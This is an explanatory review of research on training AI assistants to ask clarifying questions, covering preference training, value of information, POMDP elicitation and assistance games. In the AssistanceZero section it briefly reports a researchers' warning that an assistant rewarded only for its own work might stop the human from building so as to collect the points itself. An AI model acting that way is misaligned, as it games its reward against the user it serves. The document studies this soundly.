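# Training AI assistants to ask clarifying questions about what users want

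## What is a clarifying question, and why do assistants guess instead?

A clarifying question is one that an AI assistant asks its user, before or during a task, to find out what the user wants. The assistants in this report are chatbots and software agents that run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text. People rarely tell an assistant everything that matters. A request is underspecified when it fits several outcomes that the user would not value equally. The assistant then has to choose one, and it usually guesses. A growing body of research tries to train models to ask instead, at least when the answer is worth the interruption.

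*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) compares an assistant's options when a user asks, "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?" The assistant can guess that the event is, say, a wedding and judge the outfit by that. It can hedge, with a paragraph each for a wedding, a job interview and a barbecue. Or it can ask what the event is. A guess is quick to read but useless if the event is a funeral. A hedge probably includes the right answer, but the user has to find it. If the assistant asks, the user has to reply before getting any answer. Herlihy and colleagues call more than three questions at once an interrogation, and they doubt that any rational user would sit through an open-ended one.

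Users often leave out information, which makes their requests hard to answer well. Herlihy and colleagues ran a classifier over 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it marked more than 23% as incomplete in this way. Many OpenAssistant users have experience with prompting, so novices may well leave out more.

### What a request can leave out

Sometimes the words themselves are ambiguous. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) shows GPT-4 and Gemini each answering a question about "football" as if the word had only one meaning. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) lists subtler cases. The answer to "Who was the president?" depends on the year, and the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on which of three films the user means. Only the user knows which meaning they intended,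 although the rest of the conversation often makes it clear.

Missing facts are different, because the assistant can find some of them itself. It can look up a museum's opening hours, but not whether the user is allergic to nuts, unless the user has told it before. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives a test for factual questions: the assistant should ask when the user can clear up the question by saying what they meant, without having to know the answer. If the question is clear and the assistant doesn't know the answer, it should say so, because asking the user would only return the question to them.

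Unstated preferences, such as length, audience, budget and acceptable risk, pass this test almost by definition, but false premises mostly fail it. If a user asks when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, the assistant should say that he won only one. It can then ask what the user wanted to know, if that is still unclear.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of their queries. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches over many steps and writes a report with citations. They compared the first and final wording of 203 queries and found that 176 had gained information by the final version. Among these 176, the first version lacked scope (a period, place or population) in 45% of cases, the precise technical term in 37% and a preference about the answer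 in 33%.

Wen and colleagues then removed such details from benchmark queries and gave the edited queries to three agents. The agents' reports matched the original need less well, especially when the query lacked scope or terminology, but their citations stayed about as accurate. A user would get a well-sourced answer to a somewhat different question. Removing preferences had less effect, though one of the three benchmarks had only 27 queries that included a preference.

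### The vocabulary of training

The *hidden intent* consists of the goals, limits and preferences that the request leaves out but that determine whether a result suits the user. The assistant can't see it, but it can have a *belief*, a probability for each possible hidden intent, which it updates after each answer. In the outfit example, the belief might start at 50% wedding, 30% interview and 20% barbecue. If the user then said the event was in an office, nearly all the probability would move to the interview.

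A *policy* is the model's learned way of choosing what to say or do next. Training adjusts the policy to increase a score called the *reward*, which trainers can calculate by letting the policy hold conversations and scoring the results. A *rollout* is one sampled conversation, or the rest of a conversation sampled from some point on. Real people are too slow and expensive to take part in many thousands of rollouts, so the user is usually played by a *user simulator*, a second language model with the hidden intent in its instructions.

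Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, trained an assistant to ask questions about writing tasks from professionals in 25 fields. The assistant received each task's goal and input material. The user simulator also received the recommended procedure and the required format, which served as the hidden intent. The assistant could ask up to five questions in each rollout. A question earned a reward of 1 if answering it required a sentence from the hidden material and 0 if not, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the policy towards questions that earned the reward.

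### Why preference training favours the guess

Preference training, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), shapes much of how most assistants respond. A rater reads a conversation that ends with the user's message, compares candidate replies and marks the better one, without seeing what the user would have said next. Training then makes the assistant more likely to give replies like the one the rater chose.

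Herlihy and colleagues write this down as two different objectives. Let θ be the hidden intent, q the request, a₁, a₂ and so on the assistant's replies, o₁, o₂ and so on what the user says back, and U the value of the exchange to the user. Slightly simplified, preference training looks for the policy with the highest average of

U(θ, q, a₁), over requests and intents as raters see them,

whereas users would be best off with the policy that has the highest average of

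U(θ, q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …), over requests and intents as users have them.

A clarifying question is valuable almost entirely because it makes a better answer, a₂, possible. The first formula leaves out a₂ but includes a₁, so it penalizes the question for not containing an answer. The raters also aren't the users, so they have to supply θ themselves, and a rater who reads the request in the most obvious way will see nothing wrong with an answer that assumes the same reading.

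Suppose five people ask about football, three meaning the American game and two meaning soccer. One reply explains the American game, and another asks which sport they mean. If people judge the replies immediately, the first may win by three votes to two. After one more exchange, though, the question has led to the right answer for all five people, while the guess is still right for only three. Zhang and colleagues speculate that current labelling practice encourages guessing in much this way, and they propose basing preferences on a simulated next exchange.

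Some direct evidence comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained the open model Mistral 7B in the two usual stages, first by imitation of example conversations and then by preference training. At ten checkpoints in each stage, they had the model write the supporter's next turn in emotional-support conversations and compared its choices with the human supporter's. Imitation made no clear difference, but the longer preference training went on, the less the model's clarifying questions fell where a human had asked one (a correlation of −0.78 with training steps). In the preference data, 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones.

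These results need caution because the preferences were synthetic and the count included any question, so even a polite offer of more help at the end would qualify. In the Mistral run, agreement with humans fell, but the share of turns with a clarifying question was tiny both before and after (0.47% and 0.93%). The same team also looked at models that other researchers had trained on real human preferences. In those models, the rate of clarifications, follow-up questions and acknowledgements dropped by an average of 7.0% under one algorithm and 12.1% under another. So preference data on single replies probably do discourage questions. The strength of the effect inside the big labs is unknown, since they keep most of their data private.

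### How often models ask

In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 took the expert's role in conversations involving emotional support, teaching and persuasion. Its turns were 77.5% less likely than a human's to contain one of the three acts. Even humans asked clarifying questions infrequently, in 3.05% of turns when giving emotional support and 3.77% when teaching. GPT-3.5 asked them in 0% and 0.57% of turns, respectively.

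*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in real chat logs, where assistants clarified in 2% of their turns and gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45%. Human assistants in a comparison dataset also clarified in 2% of turns, but users corrected or rephrased in only 7% of their turns with them, compared with roughly 23% with chatbots. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but asking few questions seems harmless when the assistant has understood. The researchers also built a benchmark from 1,740 real prompts to test whether models ask questions at the right moment. Models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 generation correctly held back on 96% of the prompts that needed no question, but took the right initiative on about 2% of the others.

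Failure to notice the gap explains only part of this. Su and Cardie gave ten models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among them, a sample of 1,000 search questions. Told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, the models often caught 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. Told simply to answer, even the most inquisitive asked for clarification on only about 5%. (Most of them also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so "knowing" in the paper's title is a bit generous.)

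That paper is from May 2026, but its models are older. Two other papers count the questions newer models ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models on underspecified office tasks, with a tool for asking the user. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a partner tells the model which piece to place.

| Test | Model | Share with a question |
|---|---|---|
| *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, per session | GPT-5.2 | 52% |
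| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% |
| *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, per turn, text version | GPT-5 | 23.8% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 8.8% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 1.6% |

Models now sometimes ask clarifying questions, but newer models don't consistently ask more than older ones, and GPT-5.5 asked much less than GPT-5. Models that ask often don't necessarily ask good questions. In *LHAW* (2026), another test on long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked needless questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any, while the Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly every model asked fewer questions than ambiguous programming tasks required, and that extra thinking before the reply did not raise the number. In *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), where success depends on asking at the right point in a search, Claude Opus 4.7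 reached only 39.8% accuracy.

Wen and colleagues saw much the same with GPT-5.4 and two specialised research agents. In most runs, the agent showed no sign of noticing the gap. When an agent did notice, it usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, those runs lost more quality than runs where the agent showed no sign of noticing, perhaps because agents mainly notice serious gaps. Later models may behave differently.

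### What an early guess costs

How much a wrong guess matters depends on how easily it can be corrected. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) tested this by cutting 600 complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight, then reveals over later turns that he needs 60 snowballs, that he makes 20 an hour, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that calculates the answer before it learns about the melting gets three hours instead of the correct five.

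Fifteen models scored on average 39% lower this way than with the full instruction at the start. With all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The models' best runs scored only 16% lower, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. In the coding and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first did so in the last fifth. The timing was not randomly assigned, so part of that difference may reflect which problems models tend to answer early. The simulator also gave the next piece whether or not the model had asked for it, so the experiment measures the harm from guessing but not how much asking would have helped.

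*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the diagnosis. It argues that a tentative early answer is not in itself a mistake, and that the simulated users were oddly passive, letting wrong assumptions stand where a real person might object. Laban and colleagues think their simulation overstates the models' performance, because every simulated conversation that runs to its end supplies all the necessary information, and real ones may not. Both points seem fair, though they suggest the results are biased in opposite directions.

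Later tests have confirmed the loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a widespread drop on 750 questions that require several steps of reasoning, although for some systems much of the drop came from the rewording alone. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports that scores fell by up to roughly 30% when users added to or revised their wishes during the conversation. The models it tested included GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The tests differ too much to tell whether newer models recover from a bad guess better than those from 2025.

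## How much is the answer to a question worth?

Bad guesses and questions both inconvenience the user, so an assistant deciding whether to guess or ask needs to estimate what the answer would be worth. Two fields developed ways to do this long before chatbots existed. Statisticians who design experiments measure how much an answer would reduce uncertainty. Decision analysts, who study how to choose well when facts are missing, measure how much it would improve the final choice. The two measures can rank the same pair of questions in opposite orders.

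### Two formulas

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley introduced a measure of the information that an experiment provides. He derived it from Claude Shannon's work on communication, which measures uncertainty by *entropy*. If θ is the hidden intent and p(θ) is the probability that the assistant's belief gives it, the entropy is

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ), summed over the possible intents.

The unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when the assistant is certain, 1 bit when two intents are equally likely and 2 bits when four are. The *information gain* of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy once the user has given an answer, r:

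information gain = H(θ) − Σ P(r) H(θ | r), summed over the possible answers.

Statisticians still widely use "Lindley's measure" to design experiments (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010, *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*). Lindley applied it to experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". But an assistant usually has to reach a decision, such as which draft to send or which room to book.

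Decision analysis starts from that decision. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the idea in a 1961 book, and Ronald Howard developed it in 1966 under the name *value of information*. Let a be an action the assistant could take and U(a, θ) its worth to a user with intent θ. Then

value of information = Σ P(r) maxₐ E[U(a, θ) | r] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)].

To calculate the first term, the assistant finds the best action for each possible answer, then averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) calls this average "posterior expected utility". The second term is the expected result if the assistant acts now and takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs. This term is the same for every question, so the question with the highest first term also has the highest value.

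*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) uses one method to calculate both information gain and value of information. The method updates the belief by Bayes' rule for each possible answer, scores each new belief, and averages the scores. The best question is the one with the most information gain if the score is minus the entropy, or the one with the highest value of information if the score is the expected worth of the best action.

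### Booking a hotel

Suppose a guest asks an assistant to book a room, and two hotels have rooms available. There is a 0.2 probability that the guest needs step-free access. Hotel X is worth 0 to a guest who needs it and 10 to a guest who doesn't, while Hotel Y is worth 7 to either. Both hotels offer rooms in the same two styles of decor, and the guest is equally likely to prefer either one.

If the assistant doesn't ask a question, it books X, because X has an expected worth of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and Y has an expected worth of 7. It could instead ask about decor or access before booking.

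| Question | Information gain | Expected result with the answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decor do you prefer? | 1 bit | 8 | 0 |
| Do you need step-free access? | 0.72 bits | 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.4 | 1.4 |

Asking about decor removes more uncertainty than asking about access, but the assistant would book hotel X whatever the guest said about decor. One of the two possible answers about access would change the booking. An assistant that chose questions by information gain would ask about decor, and one time in five it would book a hotel with steps for a wheelchair user.

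The assistant can also use this value to decide when not to ask, provided that the burden of a question is measured on the same scale as the hotels. If asking about access takes off 1 for the guest's time and bother, the expected result is 9.4 − 1 = 8.4, which beats 8, so the assistant should ask. If it takes off 2, the result is 7.4, and the assistant should book X and accept the risk. Information gain is measured in bits, so it can't be compared with the burden in this way. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) divides the gain by the burden and selects the question that yields the most information per unit. This ranks the questions, but a fixed budget is needed to end the questioning.

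An answer's value depends on how much it improves the assistant's choice, so the best question to ask is not always the one the assistant is least sure about. Let p be the probability that the guest needs step-free access. When p is below 0.3, the assistant would book X without asking, and the answer is worth 7p because it raises the result from 0 to 7 for guests who need access. When p is above 0.3, the assistant would book Y without asking, and the answer is worth 3(1 − p) because it raises the result from 7 to 10 for everyone else. The value peaks at 2.1 when p is 0.3, where the two hotels look equally good. Information gain peaks at p = 0.5, where the assistant is least sure, but the answer is worth only 1.5 there.

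Neither measure can be negative before subtracting the penalty for asking. An assistant acting for the guest can always ignore an answer, so having it can't lower the best expected result. If every possible answer would leave the belief unchanged, both measures are zero. A question with no information gain is therefore never worth asking, and one with high information gain may not be either.

### Why anyone counts bits

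Information gain does have the big advantage of not requiring U. The value of a question can't be calculated until someone has said, for example, that hotel X is worth 10 and hotel Y is worth 7, and for many requests (a eulogy, say, or a web page redesign) nobody has such numbers. The assistant may also not know yet which decisions an answer will affect. A recommender that is likely to serve someone for years might reasonably ask about their taste in decor even though tonight's hotels don't differ in decor.

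*Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) compares several rules for choosing a question. One chooses at random. Another uses information gain about the user's preferences, regardless of how good the available items are. A third uses value of information, and can also end the questioning when the best remaining question is worth less than a set tolerance or the cost of asking.

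An assistant might be able to use the decision-analytic approach without knowing the payoffs. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this problem in which the possible situations and actions are fixed but the payoffs are left open. It looks for the largest factor by which extra information could multiply the expected result under any non-negative payoffs. In one example, a buyer decides whether to take a used car that is equally likely to be good or a lemon. A perfect inspection can at most double what the buyer expects to get. A small factor guarantees that the information can't matter much, whatever the person wants.

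The guarantee is rather weak for choosing questions, though. The access question and the decor question tie at 2 on this measure, because for each there are some payoffs with which the answer would double the result. The number can also be hard to calculate. Berker and colleagues prove that deciding whether full information reaches a given factor is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of other hard problems. The calculation becomes manageable when the decision maker can confuse only a few situations at a time.

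So to tell a useful question from a pointless one, an assistant needs at least a rough idea of what its actions are worth to the user. In the hotel example, it would be enough to know that steps can ruin a stay and that the decor is the same in both places.

### Two questions that pay off only together

The formula for value of information assumes that the assistant acts as soon as it has one answer. Decision analysts call this assumption *myopic*, and it can make a useful question look worthless.

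Suppose hotel X is full. Hotel Y is still worth 7 to anyone, and a country hotel, Z, is worth 12 to a guest who has a car and likes walking, but 0 to everyone else. The guest has a car with probability 0.5 and, independently, likes walking with probability 0.5. The expected worth of Z is 0.25 × 12 = 3, so the assistant would book Y.

If the assistant asks about the car and the guest has one, Z's expected value rises to 0.5 × 12 = 6, which is still below Y's 7. If the guest has no car, it falls to 0. The assistant books Y in both cases, so the question is worth nothing. By symmetry, the question about walking is also worth nothing. But if the assistant asks both questions, it books Z for a quarter of guests and Y for the rest. The expected value is then 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 7 = 8.25, so the two questions together are worth 8.25 − 7 = 1.25.

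If each question reduces the gain by 0.5, asking both at once leaves a net gain of 0.25. Asking about the car first, and about walking only if the guest has a car, on average takes 1.5 questions and leaves a net gain of 0.5. Krause and Guestrin draw the same distinction between picking a set of observations in advance and following a conditional plan, in which each choice depends on what has come before. A myopic assistant would book Y without asking either question.

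Information gain avoids this particular trap, since each question yields 1 bit. (It would be just as keen to ask about the decor.)

A calculation that looks only one question ahead will miss a pair of questions that would shift a prediction dramatically together when neither would alone. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) warns of this problem, which is well known in recommendation research. Zhao and colleagues use one-step selection themselves, but cite a proof that it can be arbitrarily worse than looking even two steps ahead.

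People use it anyway because the computation needed for proper planning grows very quickly. With ten yes-or-no questions to choose from, a plan for asking three has to pick the first question, a second for each of the two answers, and a third for each of the four pairs of answers. That makes 10 × 9² × 8⁴ possible plans, more than three million. Krause and Guestrin found efficient methods for cases where the unknowns form a chain, each depending directly only on its neighbours, as with temperatures over a day. They also showed that for even slightly richer structures, the general problem is probably harder than NP-complete problems.

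*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first published in 1991) uses the statistical regularity of large samples to estimate the combined value of many medical tests without evaluating every possible sequence of tests.

### Planning an interview

One-step selection can still do well in practice if the assistant repeats it after every answer. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied it to prenatal testing. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities, or neither. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, and the riskier one is more accurate and available earlier. The best choice depends heavily on how she feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Clinics at the time often ignored this and recommended testing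 to all women over 35.

The model had 108 possible outcomes, far too many to ask about one by one. Chajewska and colleagues started instead from a belief about what women in general want, which they estimated from the recorded preferences of 51 women. Their program then repeated four steps:

1. Find the best plan on the current belief.
2. Estimate how much the woman would lose, on average, if the program recommended that plan now.
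3. If the expected loss is below a set threshold, stop and recommend the plan.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest one-step value and update the belief on her answer.

Each question was a *standard gamble*, a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with some probability and the worst one otherwise. Each answer shows whether the woman rates the certain outcome above or below that probability, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1.

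On records not used in the estimate, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with a looser threshold, depending on the woman's age, and 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter one, and it never needed more than 16. With the looser threshold, the average loss from imperfect knowledge was 0.01 to 0.04, and the worst was 0.28. The program usually overestimated the remaining loss, so it tended to ask slightly too many questions. Its questions were fairly easy. The first one typically fell 0.41 away from the point where the woman would have found the choice hard, probably because a question near that point rarely changes the plan.

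These numbers are encouraging, but they come from 51 records rather than live interviews. The program also had a fixed list of outcomes and a database for setting its initial probabilities. A chatbot has neither, so it would have to get its probabilities from the language model itself.

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, tackled the short-sightedness. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is what the user wants. The system can either make a final decision or ask a question q at a cost c(q). Slightly simplified, the value V of holding a belief P is the larger of two quantities:

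- the expected worth of the best decision the system could make now;
- the highest value, over all questions, of −c(q) + Σ P(r) V(Pᵣ), where Pᵣ is the belief after answer r.

This formula differs from the one-step formula in having V on the right. After an answer, the system can ask again instead of acting, so the value of the first question includes whatever later questions would add. The same formula determines when to stop asking, since the system acts as soon as the first quantity is larger than the second.

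Boutilier built an example to show how much this matters. Six outcomes form a ring. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes, valued at about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, valued at about 0.05 each, but the system doesn't know which pair the user loves. It can choose among six gambles, each leading to one of two neighbouring outcomes with even odds, or a safe option that guarantees an outcome worth about 0.75. If the system asks about one outcome and learns that the user loves it, two pairs are still possible, and the best gamble is worth about 0.725, slightly less than the safe option. If the user dislikes the outcome, the best gamble is worth even less. No single answer changes the decision, so the one-step method asks nothing and takes the safe option. But two or three well-chosen questions would identify the pair and raise the result to about 0.95 if the answers are correct,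 and each question subtracts only 0.02.

The planner found such sequences, but it also often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. These failures came from a loose approximation of V, which Boutilier had to approximate because a belief about someone's preferences can take infinitely many forms. For a problem with only four outcomes, the main calculation took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. But the system did this calculation in advance, and choosing a question during the interview then took a few hundredths of a second. Training a policy on simulated conversations similarly does much of the computation before the real conversation starts.

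### When a shortlist is the best question

An assistant can also learn what someone wants by showing them some options and asking which they like best. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that, under very general assumptions, the assistant doesn't have to compromise between showing the options it would learn most from and showing options the user would be glad to have. Their longer treatment, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020), also covers systems that guard against the worst case instead of assigning probabilities to what the user wants.

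Take a set S of k options. As a recommendation, it is worth whatever the user gets by picking from it:

Σ P(the user picks x) × E[worth of x | the user picks x], summed over the options in S.

As a question, it is worth more or the same, because after seeing the pick the assistant can recommend anything, including an option outside S:

Σ P(the user picks x) × max over all options y of E[worth of y | the user picks x].

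We can turn the best possible question into a shortlist by replacing each option x with what the assistant would recommend after the user picked x. If users choose without mistakes, recommending this shortlist is worth at least as much as asking the original question. So the best shortlist is worth as much as the best question of the same size, and the assistant can use one set both as a question and as a shortlist.

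In the first hotel example, the assistant could offer both X and Y and mention that X has steps. A guest who needs step-free access would take Y, and everyone else would take X. The expected result is 9.4, the same as when the assistant asks about access, and the guest never has to discuss their mobility.

A good shortlist covers different things the user might want, so the two options with the highest expected worth may make a poor one. Suppose a third hotel is almost identical to X, also has steps, and is worth 9.9 to guests who can climb them. Its expected worth is 7.92, above Y's 7. But neither X nor the third hotel is worth anything to a guest who can't climb steps, so a shortlist of those two is worth only 8, compared with 9.4 for X and Y.

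Even if users sometimes err, picking each of the wrong options with the same small probability, the best shortlist of up to k options is still the best question of that size. If they err more often when options are close in worth, which seems more realistic, the shortlist is nearly the best question, and Viappiani and Boutilier calculate a limit on how far it can fall short. But the theorem covers one question at a time, so a shortlist chosen this way, like any other one-step question, doesn't take later questions into account.

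### Assistance games

In all these methods, someone writes down in advance which questions the system may ask, and the user only answers. In a more general model, the *assistance game*, a human and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Fern and colleagues called this a hidden-goal Markov decision process, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines the game as follows.

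At the start, chance draws a situation and a hidden goal θ. At each step t, with the world in state sₜ, the human takes an action hₜ and the assistant an action aₜ. Both receive the reward R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ), and the world moves on. The human chooses with knowledge of θ. The assistant chooses from the history of states and actions so far. Together they try to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ)], summed over the steps,

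where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

If the assistant can send messages, a question is one more action, with no reward of its own. It is worth asking when the later gain exceeds the loss from the delay. In the hotel game, where a question lowers the reward by 1 for both players, the assistant asks about access because that raises the result from 8 to 8.4. It doesn't ask about decor because that would lower the result to 7. Once the human's way of acting is fixed, the assistant's side of the game is a POMDP like Boutilier's, except that the assistant can learn from anything the human does. If a guest clicks past every hotel with stairs, for example, the assistant can infer the answer to the access question without asking it.

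Boutilier pointed out that a system could use knowledge of a user's preferences to raise its own profit, and that the user might then want to hide those preferences. An assistance game rules this out by definition, because the assistant and the human share the same reward. This definition doesn't guarantee that training can produce such an assistant.

For years researchers could solve only versions with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues moved to the building game Minecraft. The human and the assistant build a house together, but only the human sees the plan. The grid is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each block placed or removed correctly and lose 1 point for each mistake.

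A popular reinforcement-learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training the assistant mostly made mistakes, so it learned to do almost nothing. A basic version built 0% of the house, and the best of several modified versions built 7%. (Some of the modifications rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might then stop the human from building in order to collect the points itself.)

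AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. One neural network predicts the hidden plan and the human's next move, and a search procedure uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions, much as the program AlphaZero does for chess and Go. With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. In a later comparison, it built 26%, while an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3%.

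After a practice round, real players built the same house alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with a human expert, in random order. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. After a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it would often remove the others itself.

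This was an advance in scale, but the assistant never asked questions. It could move, place blocks and break them, and it learned the goal by watching. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a version for language models in which the actions are messages and the hidden goal is a written task. One model would play the user, and another would judge whether the conversation completed the task. They expect such training to encourage clarifying questions, especially when a task is too complex to describe in a message or two, but the 2025 experiments don't test this.

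### What the calculations take for granted

All these calculations require an estimate of how much a question burdens the user. Boutilier gave each question a constant burden "to keep the model simple" and said that it would often be reasonable to vary it by user. Chajewska and colleagues note that a question about a gamble is harder to answer when the gamble is close to the person's point of indifference, and that a second question in a row about the same outcome is easier than one that returns to an earlier outcome. Zhao and colleagues measured the burden by having paid online workers answer different kinds of questions about ranking hotels. Few assistants could do the same for each of their users. In the hotel example, booking becomes better than asking when the burden exceeds 1.4, so an assistant that mistakes a busy guest for a patient one will ask when it should have booked.

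The assistant also needs to know how answers relate to intents. If guests misread the access question and answer it wrongly 20% of the time, the answer is worth 0.64 instead of 1.4. A "yes" would leave the assistant at even odds, more uncertain than before it asked. If the assistant believes that guests always answer correctly and asks at a penalty of 1, the expected result is 7.64, which is worse than booking X without asking.

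Such errors are common in practice. Chajewska and colleagues cite evidence that different ways of eliciting preferences produce very different results for the same person, and that even the order in which gambles are presented affects the final numbers. In training, a simulated user serves as the answer model, and a plausible simulation can be badly wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried simulated builders that simply maximised reward. The one trained with PPO finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The simulation they finally used combined planning with imitation of five recorded players and built at close to the human pace.

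Finally, the hidden intent has to stay fixed. In Boutilier's model the user's preferences never change, and in the assistance game θ is drawn at random once, before anyone acts. Viappiani and Boutilier call the idea of a "true" utility function a methodological convenience, because people often form preferences while they are choosing. They argue that an assistant still has to find out what those preferences are, however the user came to have them. That seems right for the guest who needs step-free access, but less clearly so for one who had no view on decor until the assistant asked.

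## Can a language model estimate that worth during a conversation?

The hotel calculations used supplied numbers, but an assistant writing a eulogy must estimate its own. Nobody can list every eulogy the user might want or every answer they might give to a question. To use the formulas, the assistant needs a list of possible hidden intents, a probability for each, and a prediction of how a user with each intent would answer. To calculate the value of information, it also needs a score for each possible result.

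A language model can write a plausible version of each of these. Several research groups have built systems that do this without retraining the model. The systems differ mainly in how much of the estimating they leave to the model.

### Ten features of a news article

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, gave the language model only the parts of the job that involve words. Their system, OPEN, learns which news articles a person would like to read. GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. A separate statistical model then describes the reader's taste with ten weights, one per feature. An article's score is the sum of the weights of the features it has. If A and B are the scores of two articles, the probability that the reader picks the first is

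1 / (1 + e^(B − A)).

With equal scores the probability is 50%, and with a lead of 2 it is about 88%.

OPEN represents its uncertainty about the reader's weights with a sample of imaginary readers, each with their own weights. It selects the comparison with the highest information gain from all 990 possible comparisons between two options with two features each. GPT-4 then puts the comparison into plain English and invents an example for each option. After the real reader chooses, OPEN counts the imaginary readers who would probably have made the same choice more heavily and draws a new sample around them.

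About 40 people tried each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose between *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. OPEN's comparisons led to better predictions than those GPT-4 chose by itself. Given the same questions and answers, OPEN also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. But GPT-4's open-ended questions far outperformed the comparisons, including OPEN's. That isn't very surprising, since a typed sentence can reveal much more than a choice between two options and can mention something outside the ten features.

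### Twenty questions

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, dropped the fixed features. In their system, a possible intent is a piece of text, such as a name or a paragraph about someone's taste in films. This makes the entropy of the intent hard to use, because a model can word the same taste in thousands of ways. They therefore use a second form of Lindley's formula, which gives the same result:

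information gain = H(r) − Σ p(θ) H(r | θ), summed over the possible intents.

The first term is the uncertainty about the user's answer, r. The second is the average uncertainty about r that would remain if the assistant already knew the user's intent. All the questions are multiple choice, so the model only has to give probabilities for a few possible answers.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the formula with two questions an assistant could ask when trying to guess a famous person. "Is this person European?" might score 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" might score 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits, because knowing who the person was would barely reduce the uncertainty about the answer. Several earlier systems left out the second term, so they would have rated the two questions about equally.

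On each turn, the model writes a varied list of candidates and removes any that would make an earlier answer less than 20% likely. The rest get equal probability. The model then proposes up to 15 questions, and the system asks the one with the highest estimated gain.

The main test was the game of 20 Questions, with 100 targets in each of three categories. A second model was given the target and answered the questions. The table shows how often GPT-4o had the right answer by the end.

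| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Written reasoning before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Question that splits the candidates most evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
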